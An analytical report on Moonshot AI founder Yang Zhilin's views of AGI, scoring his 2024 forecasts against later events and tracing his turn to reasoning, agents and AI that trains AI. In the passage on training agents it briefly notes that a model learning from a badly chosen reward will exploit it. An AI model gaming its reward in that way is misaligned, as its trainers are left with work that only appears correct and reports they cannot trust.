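# Yang Zhilin on what AGI is and how far away it may be

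## Who Yang Zhilin is and what he thought AGI required in 2023 and early 2024

Yang Zhilin is a Chinese computer scientist and the founder and chief executive of Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi chatbot and language models. O'Brien (2026), in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*, reported that he comes from Shantou, in Guangdong province, and studied at Tsinghua University before taking a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019. He made his name as a researcher with two papers, *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) and *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019). He shares first authorship of both with Zihang Dai, though profiles, including the introduction to ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, tend to call Yang the first author. Both papers list the two as equal contributors, and their names appear in the opposite order on each.

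Yang founded Moonshot in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, with artificial general intelligence (AGI) as its goal. The company released Kimi that October. Kimi could take in 200,000 Chinese characters at once, and China Daily reported that a test version could take in 2 million by March 2024. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters. Yang rarely talks to the press, so this account of his early views relies mainly on two long interviews from February 2024. The Chinese technology publication Overseas Unicorn published one on 21 February, which ChinaTalk translated into English, and Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News published the other on 29 February. Moonshot was closing a funding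 round of more than a billion dollars that month, so Yang had a financial incentive to argue that his company's speciality leads to AGI.

### The vocabulary

In this report, AGI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. There is no agreed test for it, and people use the term to mean different things.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, small units that are often part of a word. In Chinese a token usually covers more than one character: Moonshot AI's *moonshot-v1-128k* (2024), a page for software developers, gives 1.5 to 2 characters per token as a rule of thumb. Most of the model's initial training consists of next-token prediction. Given the tokens so far, the model puts a probability on every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Multiplying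 these guesses together yields a probability for a whole text of n tokens:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Researchers score the guesses with a quantity called loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to what came next. A scaling law describes the regular pattern in which loss falls as the model, its training data and the computing power all grow. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) defines context length as the number of previous tokens a model can use when it predicts the next one.

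Three other terms more typical of Yang's later views already appear in 2024. Synthetic data is training data produced by a model rather than by people. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results of its own attempts. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, using tools and reacting to what happens.

### Three layers of technology

In the Overseas Unicorn interview Yang sorted the technology of AGI into three layers:

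1. Scaling laws combined with next-token prediction, a foundation that every developer shares.
2. Two unsolved problems: how to represent the whole world in one format, and how to make AI improve without new data from people.
3. The abilities that users notice, among them long context, generation across media, multi-step planning, following instructions and the various things agents do.

Yang had almost no doubts about the foundation, scaling. He said it was the only thing that had really worked in 70 or 80 years of AI research, and when Tencent News asked for the probability that it would ultimately fail, he said about zero. But he saw little room there for a newcomer, because OpenAI had spent four or five years putting resources into scaling and everyone else was converging on the same recipe. He doubted that efficiency tricks offered much of a way around this. He granted that a "mixture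 of experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, gets more parameters for the same amount of computation. But he called it too simple to think, as many in the industry did, that this would be enough to reach the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He said the deeper challenges were a unified representation and a scalable way of producing data, the two problems in his middle layer.

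He used "unified representation" to mean something that works like the 0s and 1s in an ordinary computer. A transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models, can handle a book, an article or even a video as a sequence of tokens. It has much more trouble with a large three-dimensional scene or all the files on a hard drive. Yang thought the fix had to come from architecture, and he required any architecture to be general and to keep improving as it grew. His standard example of a failure was BERT, a popular Google model of the late 2010s that learned by filling in blanked-out words. He thought BERT would have scaled well enough but could not have written an article at any size. He also said that diffusion, the technique behind most image generators, could never become AGI however far anyone scaled it.

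Yang had not always been so settled on plain next-token prediction. In *XLNet*, he and his colleagues argued that a model reading only from left to right was poorly suited to tasks that need the words on both sides. They trained XLNet to predict the tokens of a sentence in many orders, and it beat BERT on 20 language tasks. Five years later, he treated left-to-right prediction as generally accepted and wanted to replace the tokenizer, the component that splits the input into tokens.

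The other half of the middle layer is data. Yang compared current AI to a black box that produces intelligence when a power cable and a data cable are both plugged in. Text written by people is finite, so he said the next generation of AI "needs to unplug the data cable", in ChinaTalk's translation, and go on producing intelligence from electricity alone. He thought this was fairly easy for restricted subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a model can generate its own training problems. For general problems, he said there were directions to explore but no complete solution.

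Yang said only that the two problems open up an enormous space above them, so this account of why the top layer depends on this one is partly a reconstruction. The dependence is clearest for generation across media. A model that writes, draws and films has to hold text, images and video in one format, and Yang told Tencent News that nobody yet knew how to get video generation and language into the same model. Planning and agents presumably lack data, since people seldom write down every step of a long task and expert labelling is expensive, so a model that could produce its own examples would remove the shortage. Yang told Tencent News that reasoning and agents would both follow from solving the two problems, with detailed work left to do but no fundamental obstacle.

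Long context fits the scheme less well. Yang listed it in the top layer, yet he also agreed with Overseas Unicorn that an infinitely long context would make the tokenizer unnecessary, because the model could then take in raw bytes and pixels. Long context would then help to solve the representation problem. A Chinese character usually takes up three bytes in a computer file, so at 1.5 to 2 characters per token, a model reading raw bytes would need a context roughly 4.5 to 6 times as long for the same page. In the Tencent News interview Yang reversed the order, making long context Moonshot's first step and the unified model and self-improving AI the next two milestones, which he expected within two to three years. The layers are better read as showing which problems depend on which, with some dependencies running both ways. They also place OpenAI's lead in the layer where everyone converges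 and Moonshot's product among the areas still open to competition.

### "Every problem is essentially a long-context problem"

Yang told Tencent News that he had settled on long context by February or March 2023, as soon as the company existed, but his interest in it is older. The transformers of 2018 processed text in separate segments of fixed length, with no access to the previous segment. Dai and colleagues stored the network's internal state from each segment so that the next one could use it. They also had to record how far apart words were instead of their absolute places in a segment, because otherwise the model could not distinguish the position of the third word in the old segment from that of the third word in the new one.

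By 2024 Yang had turned this into a general view of progress. He argued that a language model is a new kind of computer and that context is its memory, which should grow by orders of magnitude as computer memory did. He expected fine-tuning, or retraining a model for a particular purpose, to eventually disappear, because a complete history of a user's conversations with the model would personalise it better. He also expected instructions to grow from ten words to perhaps a million. He said that every advance in architecture had fundamentally been an increase in effective context length, and he gave a series of figures to support this.

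| Method | How it uses context | Yang's figure |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Learns the meaning of a word by predicting its neighbours | About 5 |
| Recurrent network (RNN) | Reads word by word and carries a running summary | About 20 |
| LSTM | An RNN with gates that help it retain information | Several dozen |
| Transformer | Looks directly at every earlier token in its window | Several thousand |
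| Models of early 2024 | Transformers adapted for long input | Hundreds of thousands |

He added that with a billion tokens of context, today's problems would no longer be problems. He spoke of a "Moore's Law for context length" and thought exponential growth was very likely, provided accuracy kept up with length.

Yang gave no date for reaching a billion, but extrapolating from his figures gives about 2032. Word2vec was ten years old when he spoke. The increase from its 5 to Kimi's 200,000 is a factor of 40,000, or about 15 doublings, one every eight months. Going from 200,000 to a billion is a factor of 5,000, or about 12 more doublings, which would take around eight years at the same rate. This is a simple extrapolation, and Yang did not offer it as a forecast.

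It is also shaky because the series mixes different kinds of measurement. The 5 for word2vec is a training window. The figures for RNNs and LSTMs are estimates of how much text the network actually uses. Kimi's 200,000 is the maximum input it accepts, counted in characters. At Moonshot's own conversion rate, that is 100,000 to 133,000 tokens, which makes the date for reaching a billion about a year later.

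Yang's own research also fits the series badly. In one set of tests, Dai and colleagues found that an LSTM used about 400 words of context, compared with 900 for Transformer-XL. In a separate set with smaller models, a plain transformer used 128 words and Transformer-XL used 700. So the LSTM used about ten times as much context as Yang's "several dozen", while the plain transformer, which was trained on short segments, used far less than the thousands he gives for transformers. The long-run direction is surely right, but a doubling time calculated from these five points deserves little trust.

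How much Moonshot's context length has grown depends on the starting point. According to Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing*, all the K3 models accept 1,048,576 tokens and the older K2 models accept 262,144. In March 2024, the longest context Moonshot offered to developers was about 128,000 tokens. From there to K3 in July 2026 is three doublings in 28 months, only slightly slower than the series. But the test version of Kimi from March 2024 already accepted 2 million characters, or between 1 and 1.3 million tokens, and measured from that version there has been no growth. A billion tokens is still about ten doublings beyond K3.

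Yang's own account gives some reason to doubt that a context of a billion tokens would do what he hoped. He told Overseas Unicorn that scaling and the right training data would solve hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, and that multimodal and synthetic data would solve the data shortage. Neither solution is a longer context. The three layers seem to be his considered position, and the slogan about long context seems to overstate one part of it.

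### Yann LeCun's objection

All of this depends on whether a model can reach AGI by predicting the next token. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a former co-author of Yang's, thought it could not. On 18 February 2024, days after OpenAI unveiled its video generator Sora, LeCun wrote that modelling the world by generating pixels was wasteful and doomed to fail. He argued that generation works for text because text consists of symbols from a finite set, so a model can assign a probability to each option. Video is continuous and has a vast number of dimensions, which he said makes uncertainty intractable to handle. Zhang asked Yang about this argument and about LeCun's broader view that language models cannot learn true knowledge of the real world from text.

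Yang argued that good prediction is compression, and that compressing the world well enough amounts to explaining everything in it that can be explained. The link between prediction and compression is standard information theory. If a model gives probability p to what comes next, a computer can store that item in about −log₂ p bits. In Yang's example, a model asked for the capital of China gives 99% probability to the first character of "Beijing". Storing that character takes about 0.014 bits, while storing one with a one-in-a-thousand chance takes about 10. To compress well, a model has to find whatever regularities exist, and Yang saw no difference in principle between finding them in text and finding them in video. He thought video models compress the physical world while text models compress human behaviour, which has already passed through a brain, and that AI would probably need both.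 He said a next-token predictor becomes a world model if the space of tokens is general enough. He thought LeCun was exaggerating limitations that were real but technical.

He had also partly answered the charge of waste to Overseas Unicorn, saying that a model learning about a water cup should focus on its shape, which is predictable, and represent its colour as a probability distribution.

This answers only part of the objection. LeCun's complaint was that nobody can carry out the computation for high-dimensional video, and Yang replied that the computation has the right goal. They could both be right. The cup example also shows the difficulty, because most of the bits in a video go on things like colour, texture and the movement of leaves, and training a model to reduce its total loss rewards it for predicting those too. Success with text doesn't resolve the disagreement, since LeCun had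 already granted that text is the easy case. The main question is whether someone can turn the physical world into tokens without the detail obscuring the useful regularities. That is the representation problem from Yang's middle layer, and he was clear that it remained unsolved.

### Ingredients without a test

Yang did not say in either interview how anyone would recognise AGI. He came closest to defining it when Zhang asked what the world would look like in three years. He replied that there would be "some degree" of AGI, with AI able to do many of the things people do today, perhaps better. He did not say which things, or how many. In a 2024 podcast, which AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder* summarises, he compared AGI to the unseen side of the moon and called it possibly the most valuable endeavour of the next decade, but again gave no criterion.

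*Levels of AGI*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in November 2023, gave a stricter definition than Yang's, based on how a system behaves. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 348*, welcomed it as a definition that evidence could prove wrong. Yang instead lists what AGI needs: a unified representation, a source of data that does not run out, and a very long memory. He gives a target figure only for the memory, and a model could accept a billion tokens and still be bad at most intellectual work.

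## His February 2024 forecast and how it has fared

Most of Yang's dates come from one exchange in the Tencent News interview of 29 February 2024. Zhang Xiaojun asked how long it would take to reach two milestones: a single architecture that models the world across text, images and video, and AI that keeps improving without new data from people. Yang said two to three years (the end of February 2026 to the end of February 2027), possibly less. Zhang remarked that the world would then look completely different in three years, and Yang agreed, if the current pace held. When Zhang asked him to imagine that world, he said there would be 一定程度的AGI, "a certain degree of AGI". Shortening this to "AGI by February 2027" overstates his forecast, because the three-year date was Zhang's and "a certain degree of AGI" is a much weaker claim than "AGI".

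Yang seems to have explained what he meant in his next remark, that AI would be able to do many of the things people do today, perhaps better. "Many" is weaker than the "most" in the usual definition of AGI. His claim was also about ability, not jobs, since he added that the key was how people used AI.

Eight days earlier, he had made more specific claims to Overseas Unicorn. He was fairly confident of reaching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) within a year. He said text data would run short in 2024, and images and video would delay the shortage by one to two years. In 2025 and 2026, he said, most of a model's computation would go on data it had generated itself. By 2026 that might mean spending ten times as much on inference, or running the model, as on training it.

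### The price of AGI

Overseas Unicorn also asked how much more money his ideal AGI would take. He answered 百亿美元级别, which means roughly "on the order of ten billion dollars", since one 亿 is 100 million and 百亿 is ten billion. ChinaTalk correctly translates this as tens of billions of dollars, while another English translation has hundreds of billions.

His reasoning supports this reading. He said training had to grow by at least two to three orders of magnitude, and he put the cost of training GPT-4 at several tens of millions of dollars. If that cost was $80 million, for example, the growth would bring it to $8 billion to $80 billion, before the savings he expected. The interviewer did later mention a hundred-billion-dollar gamble (千亿美元), which ChinaTalk also overstates, as "trillion-dollar".

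Yang gave this price for 严格的AGI, AGI in the strict sense, but did not say when it would arrive. His dated forecast was for "a certain degree" of AGI and did not include a price. For comparison, Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of more than $20 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

### The scores

| Claim | Due | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained with 10²⁶ operations | February 2025 | Missed | Moonshot's K2, which came later, used about 3% of that |
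| Text runs short; other media buy one to two years | 2024, then 2025–26 | Partly met | Text became scarce, but synthetic data seems to have helped more |
| Most computation goes on self-generated data; inference costs ten times training | 2025–26 | Not checkable | Training moved this way, but the split is not public |
| Unified world model | February 2026–27 | Partly met | Models take in several media, with separate parts for each |
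| AI improves without human data | February 2026–27 | Partly met | AI speeds up AI research, with people still involved |
| Chinese companies may lead in some areas | February 2026–27 | Met | K3 topped a coding leaderboard |
| "A certain degree of AGI" | February 2027 | Met, loosely | The wording sets a low bar |
| Strict AGI costs tens of billions of dollars | None | Not checkable | No agreed test for AGI |
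| Scaling laws have about zero chance of failing | None | Not checkable | No failure so far, but no deadline either |
| Open models stay behind closed ones | None | Met so far | The gap was small in July 2026 |

### Computing power and data

The 10²⁶ claim is the easiest to check. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses on that token. *Kimi K2.5*, a technical summary of the model, gives 32.6 billion such "active" parameters for the K2 transformer. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 after training it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the total is:

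6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a thirtieth of the target, five months after the deadline. K3 may have fallen short too. It uses 104 billion parameters per token, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, and at that size reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 160 trillion training tokens, ten times as many as K2 used. These calculations leave out reinforcement learning, but it would have to have used an enormous amount of compute to bring K2 up to the target.

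Yang presumably meant Moonshot when he said "we", because he was answering a question about what start-ups can do with limited chips. His forecast would look more accurate if he meant the whole industry, since one outside guess puts Anthropic's Mythos, a closed model from 2026, at around 10²⁷.

He also told Tencent News that chips would not be a major bottleneck for at least the next one to two years. It is unclear whether Moonshot missed 10²⁶ because it lacked chips or because it found better uses for them. Moonshot says that changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient to train as its predecessor. That fits Yang's 2024 remark to Overseas Unicorn that any extra efficiency a company finds becomes its advantage.

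His claim about data has proved more accurate. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes using synthetic data to get more out of the available high-quality text, and a training algorithm chosen because it lets the model learn more from each token. Both are consistent with Moonshot having trouble finding enough good text. Yang told reporters in November 2024 that initial training on fixed datasets had room for perhaps half a generation or one generation of models. There is less evidence that images and video provided the extra time he expected. Moonshot trained K2.5 on text and images together from an early stage, but K2 had already become quite capable by training on text.

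The ten-to-one ratio is harder to judge. Yang imagined a model writing huge amounts of material for its own training rather than for users. He thought this would also ease the energy shortage, because many separate sites could share the work of generating the material. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at each problem, works roughly like this.

Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, while training on it takes six. A model trained once on everything it generated would therefore use three times as much computation for training as for inference. For inference to use ten times as much as training, the model would have to generate about 30 tokens for every token it was trained on. That's conceivable for hard problems where most attempts are thrown away. The ratio of inference to training could also be higher in money than in operations, because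 generating one token at a time uses chips inefficiently. But there are no public figures for the actual ratio. Epoch AI, a research group, has compared spending on final training runs with total spending on research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, but its comparison doesn't separate the cost of generating data from the cost of training on it.

Yang was at least right about the direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Yang had told Tencent News to expect a major advance from OpenAI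 in the second half of 2024, probably a model called 4.5 or 5. The advance came that September, when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. GPT-4.5 followed in February 2025.

### The two milestones

With K2.5, Moonshot has partly achieved the unified model Yang wanted. The model's transformer, with 1.04 trillion parameters, processes images and text together, but a separate vision encoder of about 425 million parameters must first convert the images into a form the transformer can use. Yang had hoped to do away with such components. K2.5 also answers only in text. Some rival models produce images as well, which is closer to his goal but still short of the three-dimensional scenes and whole hard drives he had in mind.

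The best evidence on the second milestone comes from Anthropic. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen staff. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period began the day after Yang's Tencent interview came out.

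METR estimates that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Removing 80% of the extra 0.9 leaves a pace of about 1.2, roughly what Anthropic might have managed without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

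The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can't easily check which is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

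In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

This is a large step towards what Yang predicted, but not quite the same thing. He wanted to "unplug the data cable", while METR measured how fast models improve, which is little evidence of where their data comes from. A company could double its speed by having AI write its code while still paying experts to label examples. A smaller case fits his wording better. Fortune reported that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early data for the later stages of training its Inkling model. Even that data depended indirectly on people, because K2.5 had learned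 from human writing.

### Open and closed models

Yang told Tencent News that open models were behind closed ones and that this did not look temporary. His reason was that anyone could contribute to older open-source software, but a handful of organisations still build each open AI model, and outside contributors can't afford the computation to test their ideas. Closed companies attract the talent and the money, he said, so their models would end up better. He added that it would probably make no sense for a company with a leading model to give it away, and that laggards were more likely to.

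Moonshot then released K2, K2.5 and K3 as open-weight models. K3 is the strongest evidence against his forecast. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that K3 scored 57.1 on an independent index of overall ability, fourth among 580 models. The closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher, at 59.9 and 58.9, while Claude Opus 4.8, also closed, scored 55.7. On 16 July 2026 K3 also took first place on WebDev Arena, which ranks models on blind tests of web coding. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* calls this the first time an open model had beaten every closed one on a blind coding benchmark.

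So the claim held overall, but narrowly. Moonshot itself placed K3 behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on overall performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena*. The coding result also bears out a more cautious forecast from the same interview, that in two or three years the top Chinese companies would have a better chance of leading in some areas.

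His explanation has held up only partly. He was right that open models would stay centralised, since Moonshot builds K3 much as a closed company would and then publishes it. He was wrong that money would go only to closed companies, since Moonshot raised $2 billion in May. His remark about laggards arguably describes his own company, which was behind the closed leaders when it started giving its models away.

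### How far "some degree of AGI" can be scored

Going by his own explanation, Yang has already been proved right. AI can do many of the things people were doing in February 2024, and METR's estimate suggests that these include a useful share of AI research. The forecast could have failed, since the part about AI perhaps doing things better would look poor now if progress had stalled at the level of GPT-4.

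Very little would have been enough to fulfil Yang's forecast. *Levels of AGI* had already classed ChatGPT as "emerging AGI" in 2023, so on that scale some degree of AGI existed before he made the forecast. His words are also compatible with a world in which AI does nearly everything. Jay (2026), in *Jensen Huang's outrageous statement*, reported in March 2026 that Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought AGI had already arrived. Someone who accepts that would consider Yang's forecast fulfilled a year early, while someone who wants AI to do most intellectual work could consider it unfulfilled well past February 2027.

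Yang's estimate of a near-zero chance that scaling laws would fail has a similar problem. It has no deadline, and he used "scaling law" broadly. Asked how to fix hallucination, he said the answer was still a scaling law, but with something different being scaled. When one kind of scaling slows down and another takes over, as happened with reinforcement learning, he can count it as a success. A testable version would name the quantity being scaled, the expected improvement and a date. His 10²⁶ forecast, which Moonshot missed, came closest to that standard.

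## AGI as a direction: reasoning, agents and AI that trains AI, late 2024 to 2026

Yang sounded more cautious in November 2024 than he had in his February interviews. On 16 November, Moonshot introduced k0-math, a model that works through mathematics problems step by step, and Yang took questions from reporters. KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder* gives the exchange in English. Asked about the company's core mission, Yang said it was to get users to stay. He said Kimi could still do only a narrow range of things because its reasoning was too weak and its interaction with users and the outside world too limited. Measured against the goal of AGI, he added, "we're still at an early stage".

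The new model itself had the first weakness. In Moonshot's own tests, it scored 90% as high as o1-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model, on one set of hard competition problems and 83% as high on another. It also sometimes reasoned at needless length on easy questions.

### Reasoning first

Yang thought reasoning mattered more than interaction. When a reporter asked about multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, he said that abilities such as vision are necessary, but that thinking "determines the ceiling". He suggested asking who could label the training data for a task. In his view, a task that requires someone with a doctorate is a better guide to the ceiling of AI than one that anybody could label.

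This measures what is hard for people, which is often a poor guide to what is hard for machines. A child can find their way around a cluttered room, but Yang had said in February that models struggled to represent three-dimensional scenes, among other things.

His answer also rearranged his plan. In February, his milestones after long context had been a unified model and AI that improves without new human data. Now he called mathematics and deep reasoning the second step. That step still included self-improvement, because a reasoning model learns from its own attempts, but the unified model became a lower priority and seems to have remained one. ThakiCloud's *Yang Zhilin's Vision*, a loose summary of his views from 2025, attributes to Moonshot the finding that multimodal data does little for a model's intelligence with text.

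Yang expected reinforcement learning to take over from pre-training, the initial training on a fixed body of text. He said good text was scarce, so adding computing power might no longer help. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own training material, so the main difficulty becomes judging whether its reasoning is correct, which Yang called the core issue of the approach. But he also thought that labelling just a hundred examples by hand could have a large effect, with the model doing the rest. This is close to his earlier hope of unplugging the data cable, except that the model would still need a little human data.

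Liu (2026), a writer whom Moonshot let observe the company for 100 hours, reports that Yang greeted a job candidate in January 2025 and immediately told him, "Reinforcement learning is the future." Soon afterwards, the success of DeepSeek, a rival Chinese lab, shifted investors' attention from user numbers to model quality. According to Caixin Global (2026), Moonshot cut its advertising, abandoned its K1 model and concentrated on K2.

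### The K2 interview and the brain in a tank

Yang gave the fullest account of his later views in a 90-minute interview about K2, most likely on Zhang Xiaojun's podcast in the summer of 2025. The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*, a newsletter from July 2026, presents the interview as new, but it was about a year old by then. Moonshot released K2 on 11 July 2025, and ThakiCloud's summary, which covers much of the same ground, was online by 20 October. The English quotations below are approximate because neither source is a good transcript. The AI Corner quotes a machine translation that turns Anthropic's Claude into "Cloud", and ThakiCloud says Moonshot trained K2 on 30 trillion tokens, about twice the real figure.

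Yang contrasted two ways of getting more out of a model. One is to let it think for longer before it answers. He compared such a model to a brain in a fish tank with "no connection with the outside world". The other is to make it an agent, which acts, observes the result and acts again. Both use more tokens, but an agent uses some of them to gather new information.

Suppose a shop's monthly sales report comes out 4,000 yuan too high, and the owner gives an AI the program that produces it. The brain in the tank reads the code and considers tax, rounding and refunds. It decides that the program is probably counting refunds as sales, writes a correction and stops. An agent runs the program, adds up the orders in the database and finds that the whole discrepancy falls on one day. It opens that day's records, sees that a 4,000-yuan order was entered twice, deletes the copy and runs the report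 again to check the total.

None of the agent's steps was difficult. The brain in the tank could not have found the duplicate by thinking longer, because the duplicate was not in the text it had. Longer thinking does help with a proof in pure mathematics, because the question already contains almost everything the model needs.

### Five levels that need not come in order

OpenAI's scale of progress has five levels: chatbots (L1), reasoners (L2), agents (L3), innovators (L4) and organizations (L5). Yang used the scale but doubted that a developer has to finish one level before starting the next. His example was Claude, which he thought was not especially strong at reasoning but very strong as an agent. On this account, Anthropic had bet on agents rather than longer reasoning.

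The example supports a modest version of the claim, that a model can be the best agent without being the best reasoner, though it still has to reason well enough to choose its next step. The gap may also have been temporary. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 was ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on an index of overall ability, so Yang's verdict on Claude was out of date when The AI Corner repeated it that month.

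Yang extended the argument to L3 and L4. He thought reinforcement learning generalizes better than training a model to imitate worked examples, but still mostly improves the tasks it covers. Programming came first because it is the easiest work to check, since tests either pass or fail. He called it the fingertips of a hand, with other kinds of work as the rest. To train agents for law, design or logistics, somebody has to invent practice tasks, build an environment for the agent to work in, and decide what counts as success. Doing this manually for every kind of work would take far too long, so he suggested that agents would become general only once AI could do the research involved in training them, which belongs to L4. ThakiCloud calls this "alignment research", apparently meaning the work of getting a model to do what its trainers want.

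An AI may only need to be good at machine learning to start this process, since much of the work in that field is code and experiments give numerical results. That would avoid the apparent circularity of needing an AI that is already general to design good training for every field. But skill in machine learning would not settle what counts as good legal advice, and a model that learns from a badly chosen reward will exploit it. Yang said in the same interview that managing people by reward has the same flaw, because they "hack" the reward.

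Judging by Liu's account, Moonshot itself had not reached this stage in early 2026. Its researchers started each day of a big training run by checking dashboards with hundreds of thousands of metrics, and some inspected the training data token by token. In one run, the team switched to a more precise number format halfway through because important parameters had started to behave dangerously. AI agents did a good deal of other work at the company, but people still monitored training and dealt with problems as they arose.

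Distillation is already a common, more limited form of AI training AI. A developer trains one model on the output of another, usually stronger one. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that competitors use it to acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. Because distillation passes on abilities a model already has, it falls short of Yang's L4, which requires AI to find out how to train a better model. The work described in METR's study of Anthropic is closer to L4, though people are still involved.

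### Can a direction be wrong?

The K2 interview also contains Yang's best-known remark on AGI: "AGI may be a direction. It may not be a certain step." He said nobody climbs a step and finds overnight that they have arrived. Models already beat 99% of people in mathematics and programming contests, and they surpass people one field at a time. He compared AI to the steam engine, which took a century to reorganize the economy. He had been reading *The Beginning of Infinity*, by the physicist David Deutsch, which argues that problems are inevitable and that people can solve them. He said "I hope it has no end" about the snowy mountain that he had long used as an image for Moonshot's work.

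This is less of a break with 2024 than it seems, because the phrase "a certain degree of AGI" already treated AGI as a matter of degree. The change is that he stopped giving a date, between four and eight months before the earliest due date for his two milestones.

Treating AGI as a direction makes sense of a model that wins programming contests but can't run a shop. The weakness of this view is that it sets no target that could be missed. Whether AI is doing half of all office work in 2030 or only a twentieth, it would count as having moved towards AGI. That is convenient for Yang, whose company was preparing for a Hong Kong listing in 2026 while, according to Caixin Global, its valuation rose from about $8 billion to $50 billion in roughly six months. I would not put much weight on that motive, though.

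 The interview took place well before the listing, and in February 2024, when Moonshot was also raising money, Yang did give dates.

The best reply is that people can measure movement in a direction. A country doesn't become rich on a particular day, but economists can track its income per head and check forecasts against it. Similarly, someone could list a set of jobs, measure the share of their tasks that an agent completes unaided, and predict that share for a given year. This would suit uneven progress better than a single arrival date. The idea of AGI as a direction can therefore be tested, but Yang would still have to supply the list and the prediction.

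Events could refute one of Yang's claims, that AGI will not arrive overnight. The steam engine is weak support for it, because the slow part was the economy's response. His own argument about L4 weakens the claim. If AI gets better at training AI, each generation could speed up the next, which is the usual reason for expecting a sudden jump. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. That is far from overnight, but a few more doublings would make the claim harder to defend.

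### The talks of 2026

On 10 January 2026 Yang spoke at AGI-Next, a Beijing conference where Tang Jie of Zhipu, his former teacher, also spoke. According to the summary in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Yang said that stronger agents would come from improving token efficiency and long context.

Token efficiency is how much a model learns from each token of training data. Moonshot had doubled it by using Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training). The usual optimizer, Adam, scales the adjustment to each parameter separately, while Muon accounts for how parameters depend on one another. Yang had said in the K2 interview that learning one piece of data with Muon was like learning two with Adam. When good text is scarce, this is as useful as having twice as much of it, though Moonshot can make this gain only once.

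In 2024 Yang had stressed that long context would let a model get to know its user. Now his point was that an agent needs it to remember what it has done. ChinaTalk reports that K2 could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row, such as searches or runs of a program. Over 300 calls, K2's context length leaves an average of about 870 tokens for each call, its result and the thinking in between, and K3's leaves about 3,500. Software can make room by discarding old results, but may discard something the agent needs later.

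Long runs also depend on catching mistakes. If each call had a 99% chance of succeeding and the agent could never repair an error, it would complete 300 calls only about 5% of the time. At 99.9%, it would succeed about 74% of the time. This strongly supports Yang's preference for models that can see the results of their actions, since they have a chance to notice an error and go back.

Longer contexts take much more computation because standard attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer look back at earlier tokens, compares each token with all those before it. A text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Yang presented a design called Kimi Linear, which uses a form of attention that keeps a running summary, much as older recurrent networks did, so computation grows only in proportion to length. He said it beat full attention on long tasks and ran six to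 ten times as fast.

In March he went further at an Nvidia conference, saying that raising the upper limit of intelligence would require developers to rebuild optimizers, attention and residual connections (the links that carry information past each layer of a network), according to GMT8 Press' *Yang Zhilin disclosed Kimi's technical route at GTC* (2026). Later that month, at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, he told China Daily that Moonshot was looking for new ways to overhaul the core architecture of large models (*Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*). In November 2024 he had said that he saw no fundamental problem with the architecture. He was answering a question about the shortage of data, so the two positions are compatible, but he had clearly come to expect more from redesigning the model.

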